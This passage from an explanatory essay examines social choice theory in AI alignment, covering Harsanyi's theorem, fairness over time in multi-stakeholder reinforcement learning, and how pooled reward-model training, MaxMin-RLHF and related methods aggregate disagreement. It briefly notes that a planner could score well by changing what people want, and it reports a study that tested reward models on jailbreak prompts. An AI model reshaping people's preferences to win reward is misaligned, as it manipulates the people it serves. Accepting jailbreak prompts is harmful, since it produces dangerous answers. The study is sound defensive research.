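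The theorem is less restrictive than it looks, though. Its utilities represent how people rank risky prospects, and Amartya Sen objected that such numbers need not measure well-being. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, for example, the sum of utilities favours 5 units of well-being for each of two people over 10 for one and none for the other. So the theorem does allow priority for the worse off, but it ties the amount of priority to people's caution about risks to themselves. It also leaves the weights open, and it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. (If stakeholders' predictions differ, the weights may have to shift as events prove some of them right.)

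Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to average users' utilities in RLHF. They add that their utilities concern definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's concern lotteries. A person's choice between two definite outputs doesn't reveal how much risk they would accept to get the one they prefer, so the theorem supports averaging only if the fitted scores happen to match the utilities people would use for risky choices.

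### Diamond's objection

In 1967 another economist, Peter Diamond, challenged the premise that the planner maximises expected utility. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single indivisible benefit, so giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. Harsanyi's premises then imply that tossing a coin for it is as good as handing it to Ann. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

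The mixed score above agrees with them if the planner applies it to expected utilities. The table also shows the result of scoring each final outcome and averaging the scores. The last row shows a smaller benefit that both people can share.

| Plan | Expected utilities | Score of expected utilities | Average score of final outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the benefit to Ann | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
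| Toss a coin for it | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Give each person 0.4 for certain | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose the coin has landed and Ann has won. The planner can now hand over the benefit, which scores 0.50, or toss again, which scores 0.75. The planner therefore tosses again, and does the same after every toss. So the planner never carries out the plan that looked best at the start, which was to toss once and accept the result.

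If tossing again has no effect on the benefit, this is pointless but harmless. But if each toss causes a delay that reduces the benefit's remaining value by a tenth, tossing again still scores higher than stopping, at 0.675 versus 0.5 per unit of remaining value, however many tosses there have been. After ten tosses, Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.17, compared with 0.45 if they had accepted the first result.

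Equal sacrifice has the same problem. With a benchmark of 1 for each person, a toss gives both an expected sacrifice of 0.5, while giving the benefit to Ann leaves her with a sacrifice of 0 and the other person with 1. A planner who looks only at expected sacrifices from now on will always want another toss.

#### Counting the past toss

The natural reply is that Bob has had his chance. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) retells the economist Mark Machina's story of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Abby wins. Ben argues that his mother evidently prefers tossing a coin to giving either child the treat outright, so she should toss again, but she replies that he had his chance.

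The mother judges the whole plan from its start. By that standard, a second toss held only because Ann won the first would cut Ann's chance to 25% and the plan's score from 0.75 to 0.625. To stick to her plan, she has to let events that can no longer happen affect what she does now. Two planners could face the same people, benefit and possible futures, yet one should give the benefit to Ann and the other should toss a coin, only because their pasts differ.

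Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that anyone who values fair chances as well as fair results must give up either consistency over time or judging each decision only by what can still follow from it. They suggest that organisations can help by committing everyone to the result in advance. Without such a commitment, the planner needs a trustworthy record of past chances and some agreement about how far back it goes, since Bob may say that Ann was also lucky last year.

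#### Judging final outcomes only

The other reply is to score each final outcome and average the scores, as in the last column of the table. The toss then scores 0.50, the same as giving the benefit to Ann, so the planner never has a reason to toss. This method is consistent over time and keeps expected utility for the planner.

But the planner now ranks 0.4 each for certain above the coin toss, by 0.60 to 0.50, although Ann and Bob would both rather have the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. An online essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, warns of this in AI design: adding a term for equality to an AI's objective risks choices that humanity unanimously opposes. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.)

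How serious this is depends on how much weight the agreement deserves. Ann and Bob both favour the toss only because neither knows who will lose. If they knew, one of them would object. Some philosophers cited by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore keep the Pareto principle for known outcomes and drop it for risky prospects. That seems defensible when losing would be a disaster and the planner can be sure somebody will lose. It is harder to defend when the stakes are small and the same people will face many such gambles, since their luck will largely even out.

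#### What people do

Andreoni and colleagues tested which view people hold. In the basic setup, one household already has ten of twenty lottery tickets, and the participant divides the other ten between that household and a second one. Participants most often gave all ten to the second household, which makes the chances equal. When they then learned that the winning ticket was among those ten, they split the ten evenly. Splitting them evenly whenever they include the winning ticket gives the first household a 75% chance overall.

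Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the people who switched were deliberately following a rule of making each decision fair when they made it, whatever the overall odds turned out to be. If they had simply failed to stick to a plan, those who noticed should have wanted to commit in advance. About 40% of participants did prefer to commit and about 30% preferred to stay flexible, but the people most prone to switching were disproportionately in the flexible group. When participants had to write down their full plan in advance, many still asked for both steps.

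That attitude is coherent, but ratings based on it would make poor training data for an agent. Judges who rated each step separately would approve of the equal chances and then of the reallocation, so a reward model fitted to their ratings could learn to reopen decisions that were fair when the agent made them.

### From one toss to many steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its return is the total reward over the task. When the task affects several stakeholders, the reward is a list with one number for each of them, and so is the return $R$. A developer with a social welfare function $W$ can then maximise either of two things:

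$$W(\mathbb{E}[R]) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}[W(R)].$$

The left formula is the welfare of expected returns, which evaluates people's prospects, while the right formula is the expected welfare of returns, which evaluates how things turn out. If $W$ is a weighted sum, the two are equal, and as *FairDICE* (2025) explains, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with the weighted sum as the reward. If $W$ is non-linear, such as a sum of logarithms, standard methods do not apply directly.

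Suppose the benefit for Ann or Bob is available on two days in a row, and $W$ is again half the sum plus half the lower total.

| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets it both days | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One toss, and the winner gets it both days | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| A new toss each day | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Take turns | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The welfare of expected returns is the same for the last three policies, even though a single toss for everything leaves the loser with nothing. Expected welfare is highest for taking turns, but its advantage over daily tosses shrinks with time. Over 100 days, the expected score is 75 for taking turns, about 73 for daily tosses, and 50 for a single toss.

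The two objectives also require different abilities. To maximise the welfare of expected returns, an agent may have to randomise. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a concave $W$ (one that scores a blend of two results at least as high as the average of their scores), randomised policies can achieve results that no deterministic policy can. Randomising can't improve expected welfare, because the score of a random mixture of plans is the average of their scores. But to maximise expected welfare, the agent may need to remember who has already benefited.

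#### Why one reward per step is not enough

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has one action left, which can add 1 to either person's total. If Ann has 10 and Bob has 2, helping Bob raises our score from 7 to 8, while helping Ann raises it only to 7.5. If Ann has 2 and Bob has 10, helping Ann is better. The agent's surroundings and available actions are the same in both cases, so a reward that depends only on those can't favour the better action in both.

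Their solution is to add the running totals to what the agent observes, and to reward each step by the increase in welfare:

$$\tilde r_t = W(R_t + r_t) - W(R_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the list of totals so far and $r_t$ is the list of new rewards. In the example, helping Bob earns 1 and helping Ann earns 0.5. Over a whole task everything between the first and last terms cancels, so the agent's return is the welfare of the final totals minus the welfare of the starting point. Ordinary methods then work again.

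This maximises expected welfare. Siddique and colleagues say they aim to maximise the welfare of expected returns, and they criticise earlier work for optimising expected welfare, but their own equivalence theorem is about expected welfare. The two coincide when returns are almost certain, but otherwise they can rank policies differently, as the two-day example shows. Running totals would not make the welfare of expected returns consistent, because they record what each person received and not the chances each person had. For example, Bob's total after losing a toss is the same as if there had been no toss.

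The experiments had mixed results. Siddique and colleagues took agents trained to maximise total reward and, without retraining them, used a separate network to shift their choices towards actions that would raise welfare given the totals so far. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted agents kept the two populations more balanced than agents trained on the fairness criterion from the start, and their total reward was competitive. In a simulated farm with several crops, one adjusted agent collected more in total than the original (804 against 700), but its worst-served crop yielded only 0.03, up from 0.01. The version of that agent trained for fairness from the start got 52 from its worst crop, though its total was lower, at 483. With the other two training algorithms, even training for fairness left the worst crop close to zero. So remembering who has benefited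 makes a fair policy possible, but an agent that has never learned to serve someone may be hard to steer towards them afterwards.

### Stakeholders with different time horizons

Memory can matter even if the criterion is a plain sum. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers objectives that discount the future at different rates. ("Non-Markovian" means that the reward depends on the past as well as on the current state and action.)

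In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. Play loses half its value for each day of delay, but work loses only a tenth. Adding the two objectives gives these values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

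The agent decides to play today and start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and makes the same decision, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is, that it always has some sensitivity to each objective, and that the agent never reverses a plan merely because time has passed. No way of combining objectives meets all these conditions for every possible set of discount rates. By Harsanyi's theorem, the weights must be fixed. But as time passes, the short-sighted objective's stake in the rest of the original plan shrinks faster than the far-sighted one's, and fixed weights keep restoring it, which can lead the agent to reverse its plan. If all the objectives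 discount at the same rate, the conflict disappears.

The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor at every step, so that the weights change with history. After a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent works. The agent has to store only one extra number per objective. Unlike the shifting weights that made tax reforms cycle, these prevent a reversal because they all follow from the agent's original objective.

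After ten steps, the far-sighted objective's weight has grown by a factor of about 357 relative to the short-sighted one's. Stakeholders who care most about the present soon have almost no influence, and later generations must follow a plan that suited the first. Because this is unattractive, Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which current weights gradually replace past ones. In a version where preferences drift towards occasional play, a setting of 0.9 on past weights gives the first decision maker 3.105 of a possible 3.200 and still adapts in the end. With no weight on the past, the first decision maker gets 2.635. Pitis says that how to compare value between moments in time is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle.

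#### When preferences themselves change

In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) let people's utilities change in response to what the planner does. They require the planner's reward to respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike, rank two options without regard to other options, and rely only on a shared unit of utility. The rewards that satisfy these standard conditions are those of the form $f(\sum_i U_i)$, where $f$ is an increasing function. The best policy maximises the expected discounted total of the planner's rewards.

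The choice of $f$ doesn't change how options rank at a single moment, but it matters over time. Without discounting, a utility sum of 0 followed by 16 beats 7 followed by 7 if $f$ leaves each sum unchanged, but loses if $f$ is the square root. So even though the conditions determine the ranking at each moment, they don't determine how to make tradeoffs between moments.

Kulkarni and Neth also point out that a good long-run policy will sometimes choose an option even though everyone currently prefers another, because the unpopular option leads to a better future. They accept this, and it seems right when the planner is delaying a reward, but it is more worrying when the planner can change what people want. Their criterion measures people's satisfaction by the preferences they have at the time, so a planner could score well by making people easier to please.

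### One answer or a long task

A language model that receives one reward per answer avoids most of these problems. If that reward combines several groups' scores through $W$, training maximises expected welfare minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The task ends with the answer, so there is no later point at which to revise a decision and no history to track.

It also gets no credit for balance across answers. In the running example, response A leaves sacrifices of (−1, 6), B leaves (10, −2) and C leaves (7, 2). A model that gave A 63% of the time and B otherwise would leave both stakeholders with the same expected sacrifice, about 3.1, and a smaller total than C. But A and B are each less equal than C, so a reward for small gaps within each answer favours C. If the same people use the model every day, the mixture is probably fairer to them. But if each person asks one important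 question, having had a fair chance of a good answer does little to help whoever gets the bad one. A developer who wants balance across answers can apply $W$ to each group's average reward, as many of the reweighting rules above do in effect.

The difficulties return when a model works on tasks with many steps. Suppose an assistant schedules weekly meetings for a team in two time zones, and every meeting falls late at night for one half of the team or the other. If the reward model scores each meeting separately, the two possible slots score equally well, so the assistant could pick the same slot every week instead of alternating and lose no reward.

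Language models do have an advantage here. Siddique and colleagues note that a model's earlier output stays in its context, the text it can see, whereas a standard reinforcement learning policy sees only the current state. An assistant that can read its past decisions can work out whose turn it is. This helps only if the training reward also depends on the past, and only while the record lasts. A reward model that sees one step at a time can't teach turn-taking, and an agent that summarises its context or starts a new session may lose track of who has already made sacrifices. (These are inferences from the theory, since the experiments above used small simulations and not language models.)

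One solution is to score the whole task at the end, using everyone's totals, but a single late score makes it hard to learn which steps mattered. The developer can instead keep running totals, show them to the model and the reward model, and reward each step by the increase in welfare. The developer then has to decide when the totals start. If they never reset, a new team member with a total of 0 would have priority over a colleague with 10 until the totals were level, even if the colleague had earned those 10 over several years.

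## What does ordinary reward-model training do with disagreement?

Pooled training fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. When people disagree, this applies an aggregation rule that nobody chose. A single pair of responses is enough to show why this rule often differs from the utilitarian criterion, even though the loss is an average over comparisons.

Suppose 60% of people prefer response X to response Y by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer Y to X by 3. Average utility is 0.6 higher under Y. If people always pick their favourite, X wins 60% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives X a reward 0.41 higher than Y's. Now suppose instead that people choose with logistic noise, so that those with a 1-unit preference pick their favourite 73% of the time and those with a 3-unit preference pick theirs 95% of the time. X then wins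 only about 46% of the comparisons, and Y gets the higher reward.

Both cases in the table have the same people with the same utilities, but the sharpness of their choices differs. Sharpness is a number that multiplies each utility difference before the logistic formula turns it into a probability. The last column shows the lead Y would have if the reward model had learned average utility on the same scale.

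| Sharpness | Comparisons won by X | Fitted lead of Y | Lead of Y by average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 45.8% | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 1.57 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 57.2% | −0.29 | 1.80 |
| No noise | 60.0% | −0.41 | – |

When choices are very noisy, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so each person's effect on the result is proportional to how much they care, and pooled training is nearly utilitarian. As choices become sharper, the curve flattens, first for the people with the strongest preferences. The 40% soon pick Y almost every time, so caring more adds almost nothing to their effect, while the 60% are still becoming more reliable, and the majority wins once sharpness exceeds about 1.57.

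There is also a limit to how much a strong preference can count. At a sharpness of 1, raising the minority's preference from 3 units to 300 lowers X's share only from 45.8% to 43.9%. This limit can decide the outcome. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people prefer X by 1 unit, and X wins more than 51% of the comparisons however strongly the other 30% prefer the alternative.

They also work out whom pooled training favours when utilities are weighted sums of a response's features and the feature differences between responses are normally distributed. The fitted preference is then proportional to a weighted average of everyone's preferences, and each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. A person's choice on a pair has a variance of 0.25 if they choose 50–50 and about 0.01 if they pick one side 99% of the time.

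With normally distributed data, people who care extremely strongly still influence the average, so Aouad and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that such people are ignored in the limit. A person's pull on the average is their weight times the strength of their preference. The weight falls only in proportion to the strength, so the pull levels off and an intense preference counts as roughly one vote. Compared with someone whose utility differences have a standard deviation of 1, a person with preferences ten times as strong has about 1.9 times the pull, and a person with preferences a hundred times as strong has barely more than that.

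### With many options, training counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, most obviously the judge's identity. They prove that pooled Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, here meaning the average probability that a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any response.

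The reason is fairly simple. Without regularisation, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

for every response $a$, where $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$. In other words, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response must equal the number it actually had. The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking by wins intact.)

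How a Borda count ranks two responses can depend on which other responses are included, and in training those are whatever responses the developer happened to collect. Suppose people always pick the response they prefer, and the developer adds a third response, Z, to the earlier pair.

| Response | Utility, 60% group | Utility, 40% group | Average utility | Win rate without Z | Win rate with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
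| X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 40% | 70% |
| Z | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | – | 20% |

Adding Z makes Y the winner, which happens to be the utilitarian answer. Z helps Y because everyone prefers Y to Z, while the minority prefers Z to X. A response that the majority placed between X and Y would have helped X instead. Even with Z in the data, X comes first again if the developer shows X against Y more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

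Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same rule as replacing each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averaging the percentiles across people. A response that would save someone's life and one that is merely the best of a good batch both get the top percentile. In the running example, one stakeholder ranks the responses A-C-B and the other B-C-A. If each supplies half the labels and always picks the response that is better for them, every pair splits evenly and all three responses get the same reward, although the sum, the minimum and the gap each rank them differently.

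One hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled preferences therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the answers for most users but could cause a few to miss out on college. Disagreement causes trouble in cases like this, where a minority cares a great deal about one topic. If people's departures from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the learned ranking matches average utility under mild conditions.

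Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If people always pick their favourite, the labels for X and Y are the same whether the minority prefers Y by 3 units of utility or by half a unit. But Y has the higher average utility in the first case, and X does in the second.

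A developer can detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested the method on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness, so the hidden context is the criterion rather than the person judging. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. Judging each response by the pessimistic end of its predicted spread reduced the 25% to 13% in the best version, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

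That is a useful safeguard when one of the criteria is avoiding serious harm. But it doesn't recover the utilitarian ranking, because a low score at the pessimistic end may mean only that a few people mildly dislike the response.

### Ranking a response lower although everyone prefers it

Pooled training can violate the Pareto principle, which a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights never does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that describe each response by a fixed list of features and score it by a weighted sum of them. These models resemble a common design in which a language model turns text into numbers and a final layer combines them. In the paper's setup, each judge also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, but with their own weights.

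They ask whether the learned ranking satisfies two axioms:

- *Pareto optimality*: the weaker form of the Pareto principle, which applies only when every judge prefers the same response.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so.

Bradley-Terry training fails both, and so does training with any other loss from a broad class of convex functions. The proof uses six responses, but a smaller example with four shows the problem. In it, two judges weight the features (1, 2) and a third weights them (−1, 0).

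| Response | Features | Utility, judges 1 and 2 | Utility, judge 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.867 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.538 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three judges prefer S to R. But if each judge labels every pair according to their own ranking, the best-fitting feature weights are about (0.33, 0.21), which rank S below R. Other weights would have produced the majority ranking P-Q-S-R, so this result violates both axioms.

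This happens because one set of weights has to fit every pair at once. The judges disagree about five of the six pairs. Those pairs mostly involve large differences between responses, and they largely determine the weights. R and S are so similar that misranking them adds almost nothing to the loss.

The fitted model can misrank very different responses as well as near-duplicates. If S were ten times as far from R, a refitted model would rank the two correctly, but a reward model also has to score responses that weren't in its training data. With the weights fitted above, a new response with features (−10, 10) would score about 1.2 below R, although every judge would prefer it by 10 units.

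*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes failures of unanimity to a limit on the reward model's weights. When judges disagree, large weights increase the loss because they imply great confidence about pairs that split the judges. The fit therefore uses its limited weight on pairs with common or large differences, at the expense of the others. The paper also treats written principles such as helpfulness and honesty as the voters, which makes unanimity more realistic, since three principles agree more often than a thousand people do. A reward model that violates unanimity can then give less reward to a response that is better by every principle.

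Modern reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum, which helps but does not always prevent the Pareto failure. A model free to give any score to any response ranks by Borda count, which respects unanimity. But Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a suitable bound on its parameters, even though the judges' own utilities are simple weighted sums. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover every direction evenly and all differences have the same size, but majority consistency can still fail.

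These existence results rule out the claim that ordinary training always maximises some positively weighted sum of people's utilities, with the weights hidden. They don't estimate how often a deployed reward model ranks a unanimously preferred response lower, and the constructions don't cover a large network that learns its own features during training.

#### The proposed replacement

Ge and colleagues first try counting only the majority's choice on each pair. This restores majority consistency, but they prove that any rule of this kind, using nothing but the direction of each majority, must fail Pareto optimality when rewards are linear. They then propose a rule that they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

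1. Give each response one point for every other response that it beats by majority.
2. Keep only the rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Put in first place the highest-scoring response that comes first in one of those rankings, then fill second place in the same way, and so on.

In the example, the rule returns P-Q-S-R. It satisfies both axioms, always ranks a majority's favourite first, and never demotes the top response because a judge ranked it higher. The rule remains practical to compute as the number of responses grows, and the developer needs to know only the majorities and the unanimous preferences, not each judge's full ranking.

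The rule is no closer to the utilitarian criterion, though. In the opening example it would choose X because 60% rank X first, regardless of how much the minority loses. It also determines only the order of the responses, so a developer would still have to choose the gaps between their rewards.

### How much average utility can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a trained policy can fall short of maximising average utility. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people could get half the average utility that was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses with logistic noise of sharpness $s$.

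Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}} .$$

The bound is close to 1 for very noisy choices, which matches the first row of the opening table. If a person picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

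An example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose one response gives 19% of people a utility of 1 and the other 81% nothing, while every other response gives the 81% a utility of 0.1 and the 19% nothing. At this sharpness, people's choices between any two responses split almost exactly evenly, so the first response can't be identified from the data. Yet its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

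RLHF does worse than this bound. Without a limit on how far the policy can drift from its starting model, RLHF's distortion is strictly above $D(s)$ and at most $D(s)^2$, which is about 5.5 at the same sharpness. With the usual limit on drift, the distortion grows exponentially with $s$ in some cases.

In those cases, nearly all the comparisons are between a popular response, A, and one of two others, B and C. A tiny group loves B and gets nothing from anything else. Everyone else prefers A but gets a little from C. B beats A slightly more often than C does, so B gets a higher reward than C, even though C has far higher average utility. This does no harm if the policy can produce A. But if the starting model almost never produces A, and the policy has to stay close to that model, the policy must choose between B and C, and it picks B.

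If the developer selects pairs jointly instead of drawing each response independently, the distortion has no upper limit at any sharpness. The exponential result, however, depends on comparing responses that differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the starting model. A developer who collects comparisons that way can't assume that training is nearly utilitarian, but the worst bounds don't apply to that case.

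Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. It achieves exactly $D(s)$ with or without a limit on drift, but this is a worst-case guarantee, and the method doesn't necessarily find the utilitarian optimum. In the opening example with noise-free choices, Nash learning would also pick X. Gölz and colleagues add that high average utility isn't enough for successful alignment with a varied population, and they leave measures of fairness to later work.

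### What if people differ symmetrically?

The impossibility results allow any pattern of disagreement, but Aouad and colleagues assume that people's departures from average utility are symmetric, so that for each person who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. Under this assumption, most choices between any two responses favour the one with the higher average utility. Economists often model varied preferences with normal distributions, which satisfy this condition.

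The sign estimator changes only the loss used in reward-model training. The usual loss depends on the probability the model assigns to each choice. The new loss depends only on whether the model ranks the chosen response higher, so training maximises the number of comparisons the model ranks correctly. Under a symmetry assumption and with enough data, the resulting ranking matches average utility, whereas ordinary training can remain biased. With linear utilities, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

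For a single pair of responses, both methods favour whichever response wins more often. They differ when one set of feature weights has to fit many pairs. In a simulation with artificial personas calibrated to real people, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned and the true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs on which the learned ranking contradicted average utility from 12% to 8%. It is encouraging that Aouad and colleagues did not impose symmetry on the personas, but the personas are still simulated.

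The opening example isn't symmetric, because a few people care a lot and many care a little. With noise-free choices, the sign estimator would choose X, just as ordinary training does. The Pell Grant example is asymmetric in the same way, so the symmetry assumption is weakest for the minorities with the most to lose. Where symmetry holds, the method supports the claim that a small change to current training could make its ranking utilitarian, which is more modest than the claim that current training is utilitarian.

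### Pooled training as a random draw

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look at the people affected instead of the ranking. They assume that utilities are linear, that the deployed model chooses between two responses with the probabilities learned in training, and that it receives the same mix of questions in use as in training. Pooled training then gives every person exactly the expected welfare they would get from a lottery that, for each question, picks at random one of the people who labelled it and answers as that person would.

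If labellers always pick their favourite, and each has the same chance of being drawn on every question, economists call this a random dictatorship. Nobody can then gain by lying, because a labeller's answer matters only when it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. With noisy labels, however, labellers can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

This seems to contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues, who warn that Borda counting rewards strategic answers, but the two results concern different uses of the reward model. A policy reproduces the lottery on a pair if it chooses each response with its fitted probability. In the formula for the best policy, this happens when $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model produces both responses equally often. Lowering $\beta$ optimises the reward harder and moves the policy from a proportional lottery towards always giving the response with the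 higher reward. In the noise-free example, the policy gives X 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 69% when it is 0.5 and 98% when it is 0.1.

The lottery isn't utilitarian. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any random dictatorship can fall arbitrarily far short of the best total welfare whenever more than one person counts. The worst cases again involve a few people with very strong preferences and many with weak opposing ones. The losses were limited on four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on the direction but differed in how strongly they felt. In the language-model data, with 2,387 people, some did worse under pooled training than if the model had chosen at random. The same was true under the utilitarian optimum, so a more utilitarian method would not by itself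 have protected them.

#### Effects that cancel, and effects that vanish

Wojtowicz and colleagues also ask how total welfare would change if the developer gave slightly more weight to one source of data, meaning one person's answers to one question. They prove that under pooled training these changes average to zero across the data. For the weights to maximize total welfare, the change would have to be zero for every source in use.

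The opening example at a sharpness of 1 shows how these conditions differ. Pooled training produces X 45.8% of the time, and increasing that share lowers average utility. A small shift of weight towards someone in the majority changes average utility at a rate of −0.164, while the same shift towards someone in the minority changes it at a rate of +0.246. These rates average to zero, since 0.6 × (−0.164) + 0.4 × 0.246 = 0, but the developer could still raise average utility by giving the minority's labels more weight.

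The average effect would also be zero if the utilities were completely different, because the fitted model matches the overall choice frequencies. It is therefore not evidence that training serves total welfare, though it is easy to mistake for such evidence because a zero average effect resembles the condition for a maximum.

To make the fitted lead equal the true average difference of 0.6, the developer would have to give the majority about 45% of the weight instead of 60%. The developer would need to know which group each label came from and how much each group cares, but pooled data doesn't include either piece of information.

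## What happens when fairness is written into the training objective?

Replacing pooled training with a deliberate fairness rule requires recording which group each comparison came from, or inferring it from the pattern of answers. Methods labelled "fairness" serve two different purposes. Some weigh stakeholders' interests against each other, so a policy scores badly if it leaves a group with low utility. Others equalise a property of the model, such as how accurately it predicts each group's choices or how highly it scores different kinds of text.

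### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the maximin criterion to language models. They start with a theorem about ordinary RLHF. For each group $u$, they define an alignment gap,

$$\text{gap}_u = F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi),$$

where $F_u$ is the group's average reward minus the usual penalty for drift, $\pi_u^*$ is the policy that would be best for that group alone, and $\pi$ is the policy that RLHF produces from pooled labels. They prove that the gap is at least a constant times $\varepsilon(1-\eta)$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are, and $\eta$ is the group's share of the population. With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the same for both, so a 90–10 split makes this minimum gap nine times as large for the minority.

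Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward model, but using several reward models doesn't remove the gap. Whenever two groups' best policies differ, any one policy falls short for at least one of them, and MaxMin-RLHF also ends with one policy. What it changes is who bears the gap. It works as follows:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each judge to the one that makes their labels most probable.
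2. Refit each model to the judges assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. At each training step, find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, and update the policy to raise that group's reward.

The last step compares average scores from separately fitted reward models. These scores have no common zero, and the published algorithm does not set one, so which group counts as worst off can depend on an arbitrary constant.

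In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated judges preferred positive film reviews and the other 20% preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a fairly easy case because a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

A larger experiment used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating judges from two groups with different preferences. As the ratio of the larger group to the smaller went from 1:1 to 10:1, a pooled reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy for the larger group rose only from 67% to 72%. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when judging by each group's preferences.

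| Preference dataset | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
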